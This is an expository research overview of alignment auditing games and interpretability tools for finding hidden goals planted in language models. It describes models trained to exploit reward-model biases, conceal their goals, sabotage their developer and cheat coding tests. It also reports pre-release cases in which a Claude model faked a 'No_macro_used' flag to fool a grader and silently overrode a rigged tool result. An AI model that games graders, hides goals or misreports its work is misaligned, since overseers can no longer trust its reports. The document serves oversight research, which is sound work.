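An incomplete list of concepts can't rule out an unrecognized goal, but it might be enough to find one. Researchers test this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to pursue a goal without stating it and auditors try to find the goal. The first group knows the goal, so it can count how often the auditors succeed and see which tools helped. Interpretability tools have helped in some games, but success has depended heavily on how the researchers planted the goal and on whether the tool represented that goal. None of the best-known games varied a tool's completeness score and measured the effect on success.

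### A model that exploits its graders

The most studied planted goal comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and others published in 2025. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment. Reward models have biases, and a chat model can get high scores by exploiting them instead of helping the user. Marks and others trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit these biases deliberately.

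The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The remaining five served as a test, because a model that also exploits biases it was never trained to act on has probably learned a general goal rather than 47 separate behaviors.

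Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can do this audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can repeat it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. These rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers also used this audit to develop the agent.

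Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, but they may have helped in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. For example, an auditor could notice a feature that is active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe, look up the texts on which that feature is most active, and find the Oxford study.

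This comparison is close to an experiment on completeness, because only one of the two dictionaries covered the relevant concept. An average over ordinary text would probably not show the difference, since such text doesn't mention the invented study.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B to create a model organism, which is a model that researchers give a known flaw to study it. Their model also exploited the five biases left out of its training. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed the goal, even to an automated questioner that already knew it.

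Two tricks that had worked on the original model failed in the replication. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and the other has it complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and others had obtained information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but the replication's rates were both close to zero.

A sparse autoencoder gave a better lead, even though its training data did not include the invented documents. The researchers examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's answers. One was active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding a country's population in parentheses, using needless decimal places or recommending a movie.

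In the original Llama, however, this feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. An auditor reading a label written for the original model would therefore get no hint of the planted goal, even if the label predicted the feature's activity there very well. This resembles the shopping assistant whose steering toward one brand is in a feature labeled "brand names". The researchers already knew what they were looking for when they found the connection, which they did by looking at where the feature was active in the retrained model. They did not run an auditing game, so they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditor to the goal.

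### Auditing without the training data

In practice, the data that gave a model a bad goal may be rare or hard to recognize, or no specific data may be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an auditor could find the goal in the original Haiku 3.5 variant without seeing its training data. Using only generic text, they trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and back. Both used activations from a layer just before the middle of the model.

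The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the auditor had to show in its report that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon; a list of odd habits was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

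Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent prompted the model to show one of its habits, then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which referred to "known reward model biases".

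A 13% success rate is low for one audit but more useful over several. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time, compared with at most 26% if the success rate were below 3%. Someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably improve the results, with or without training data. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder helped the agents link a bias to the general goal but didn't significantly increase the number of biases they found.

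The text descriptions had an advantage over a dictionary trained on generic text. The verbalizer that writes them began as a copy of the planted-goal model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. This advantage is fair, because a verbalizer used to audit a real model would also start with that model's knowledge, but the result may be due as much to the copied knowledge as to the quality of the reconstruction.

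The agents that could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, did better than those that could search all of it. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, apparently because they expected problems to originate there. Those with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder didn't help in that setting.

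The same experiment gives some evidence on completeness. As the natural language autoencoder trained, the variance it explained rose steadily, and its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model biases more often. But the mentions spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers don't know why. The spike may be noise in how they counted the words, or the autoencoder's ability to describe a particular concept may not improve steadily. They counted mentions on nine prompts. They didn't repeat the audit at each stage of training, so the effect of training on the audit's success rate is unknown.

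The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never the reward model. An auditor who used only that layer could have had a high reconstruction score and still missed the goal.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing auditing tools on a single planted goal can't establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, some models subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

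The researchers trained four models to have each behavior, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. They planted it with either example conversations that show the behavior or documents that describe it. To prevent confessions, they trained the model on evasive answers, and in the stricter version they also penalized confessions directly.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of investigation, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behavior. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives the success rates for several of these sets.

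| Tools besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with a second model supplying many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Having it write the user's message, with a second model supplying prompts | 53.2% |
| Having it continue plain text, with a second model supplying prompts | 58.0% |
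| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools don't use the model's activations. On models trained with documents and the milder protection against confessing, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations and the same protection, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stricter protection, these tools made the agent slightly less successful. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the four types of model.

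There were exceptions for individual behaviors. Some models criticized AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the agent identified the behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, where it thought to ask about policy after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two text-only tools, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

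Other failures had little to do with missing features. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder had relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent saw them but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating. A dictionary with a higher completeness score would not have helped, because the agent already had the clue it needed.

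Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Agents may also neglect a useful tool or lose time on misleading output. For example, steering toward honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The results for sparse autoencoders also depend on how the researchers used them. The agent saw features from 50 general questions, after another model had removed places where the active features didn't seem to share a theme. If a behavior appears only in conversations with Anthropic employees, its features may not be active on general questions. The experiment therefore tested the dictionary together with the rest of the procedure, including the choice of prompts and the agent's judgment.

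### Finding known and unknown concepts

These mixed results bear on a wider dispute about what sparse autoencoders are for. In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team reduced its work on them, partly because of the harmful-intent experiment by Smith and colleagues. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. When a linear probe used a standard dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar jailbreaks but only 0.002 on familiar ones. A test on familiar data would therefore have shown almost no loss of information.

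Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that such results concern only tasks where researchers already know which concept they are looking for, such as detecting harmful intent. For these tasks, researchers can collect examples and train a probe on the full activation, which contains at least as much information as a reconstruction of it. They can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, but a dictionary gives them a list of candidates to search. They can test any promising candidate directly, so an unreliable feature does less harm.

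One of their main examples is a study of news headlines. The researchers selected features that predicted how many readers clicked, had a model label them, and treated each label as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more clicks. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods that didn't use a sparse autoencoder. Another example is the "rabbit" feature that first suggested Claude was planning the rhyme in its couplet.

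Smith and colleagues' experience partly supports this distinction. While preparing their data, they noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. They might otherwise have missed this error. But they note that other researchers had found similar errors with simpler methods, and that in this case they had learned more from the dictionary about their data than about the model.

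If Peng, Movva and colleagues are right, auditing games should favor sparse autoencoders, because a hidden goal is a concept the auditor doesn't know. The results so far give their view only limited support. The AI regulation example fits well, but the average benefit in the 56 models was small, and there was no reliable benefit in the 2026 audit of Haiku 3.5. One reason may be that each text in the headline study came with a number to predict. An auditor who hasn't yet noticed anything wrong has no such number, and therefore no easy way to choose among thousands of accurately labeled features.

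### How planted goals differ from natural ones

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow additional training changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that emerged gradually might be spread more widely. Training on documents that describe a behavior also teaches the model words for it, which may be why models trained this way were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest, and nobody knows which type a future model with its own goal would most resemble.

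In other ways, planted goals may be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers train these models not to reveal their goals, whereas a natural goal might be visible in the model's answers. The original Llama also has peculiarities, so an auditor could report a real problem and still fail because it wasn't the planted one.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the same kinds of tools on behaviors that nobody had planted. Their automated procedure has four steps:

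1. Sample 30 answers from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have a second model look for unexpected behavior.
3. Edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how each edit changes the frequency of the behavior.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the code named its two inputs "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the names were "a" and "b". The misleading names apparently caused the mistake.

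The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Access to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle did not improve its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from three companies. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but these were often visible in the conversation anyway. For edits that changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

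This is evidence against relying on the tools to explain causes, but it doesn't directly measure their ability to find hidden goals. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the correct answers came from editing prompts, which favors methods that use only text. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the same work, a co-author expects interpretability to be most useful where prompt-editing experiments are difficult. One example is a model that avoids serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, since realistic tests with an opportunity for serious harm are hard to build.

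Access to a model's internals can help detect misbehavior that nobody planted, even without a list of concepts. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an added "observer" role, trained to answer questions about what the model has done or would do. On five tests of behaviors including flattery, lying and cheating on code, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a separate model that read only the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored below 0.7, so sharing the model's weights seems to have helped. These scores don't measure what share of the model's computation anyone understands.

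### Audits of models before release

Anthropic has used several of these methods to audit its own models before release. For the Claude 4 models in 2025, an automated agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and people reviewed the most worrying transcripts. In a separate test, the agent found seven of ten planted behaviors. The audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also used natural language autoencoders.

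In one case, Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written anything about a grader or about misleading one.

In another case, researchers used a second method to check the descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. References to deception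 appeared only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

The descriptions contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, without writing so, for 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was below 1% for conversations from ordinary users who had agreed to share their data.

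Auditors of a real model usually don't know what they missed, but a scenario in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer allowed a partial check. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions of its activations showed such suspicion. The researchers had described only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Describing every token would require generating about 500 tokens for each one, which the researchers consider impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A high reconstruction score for individual activations therefore doesn't mean that an audit covered the whole conversation.

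Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these audits as suggestive. For example, an auditor might report that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it considered the bypass illegitimate, which the report can't establish. They also note that most published case studies don't report what an auditor could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the interpretability tools added.

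Anthropic has also tested its audit process as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined five models. They identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs, this result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.
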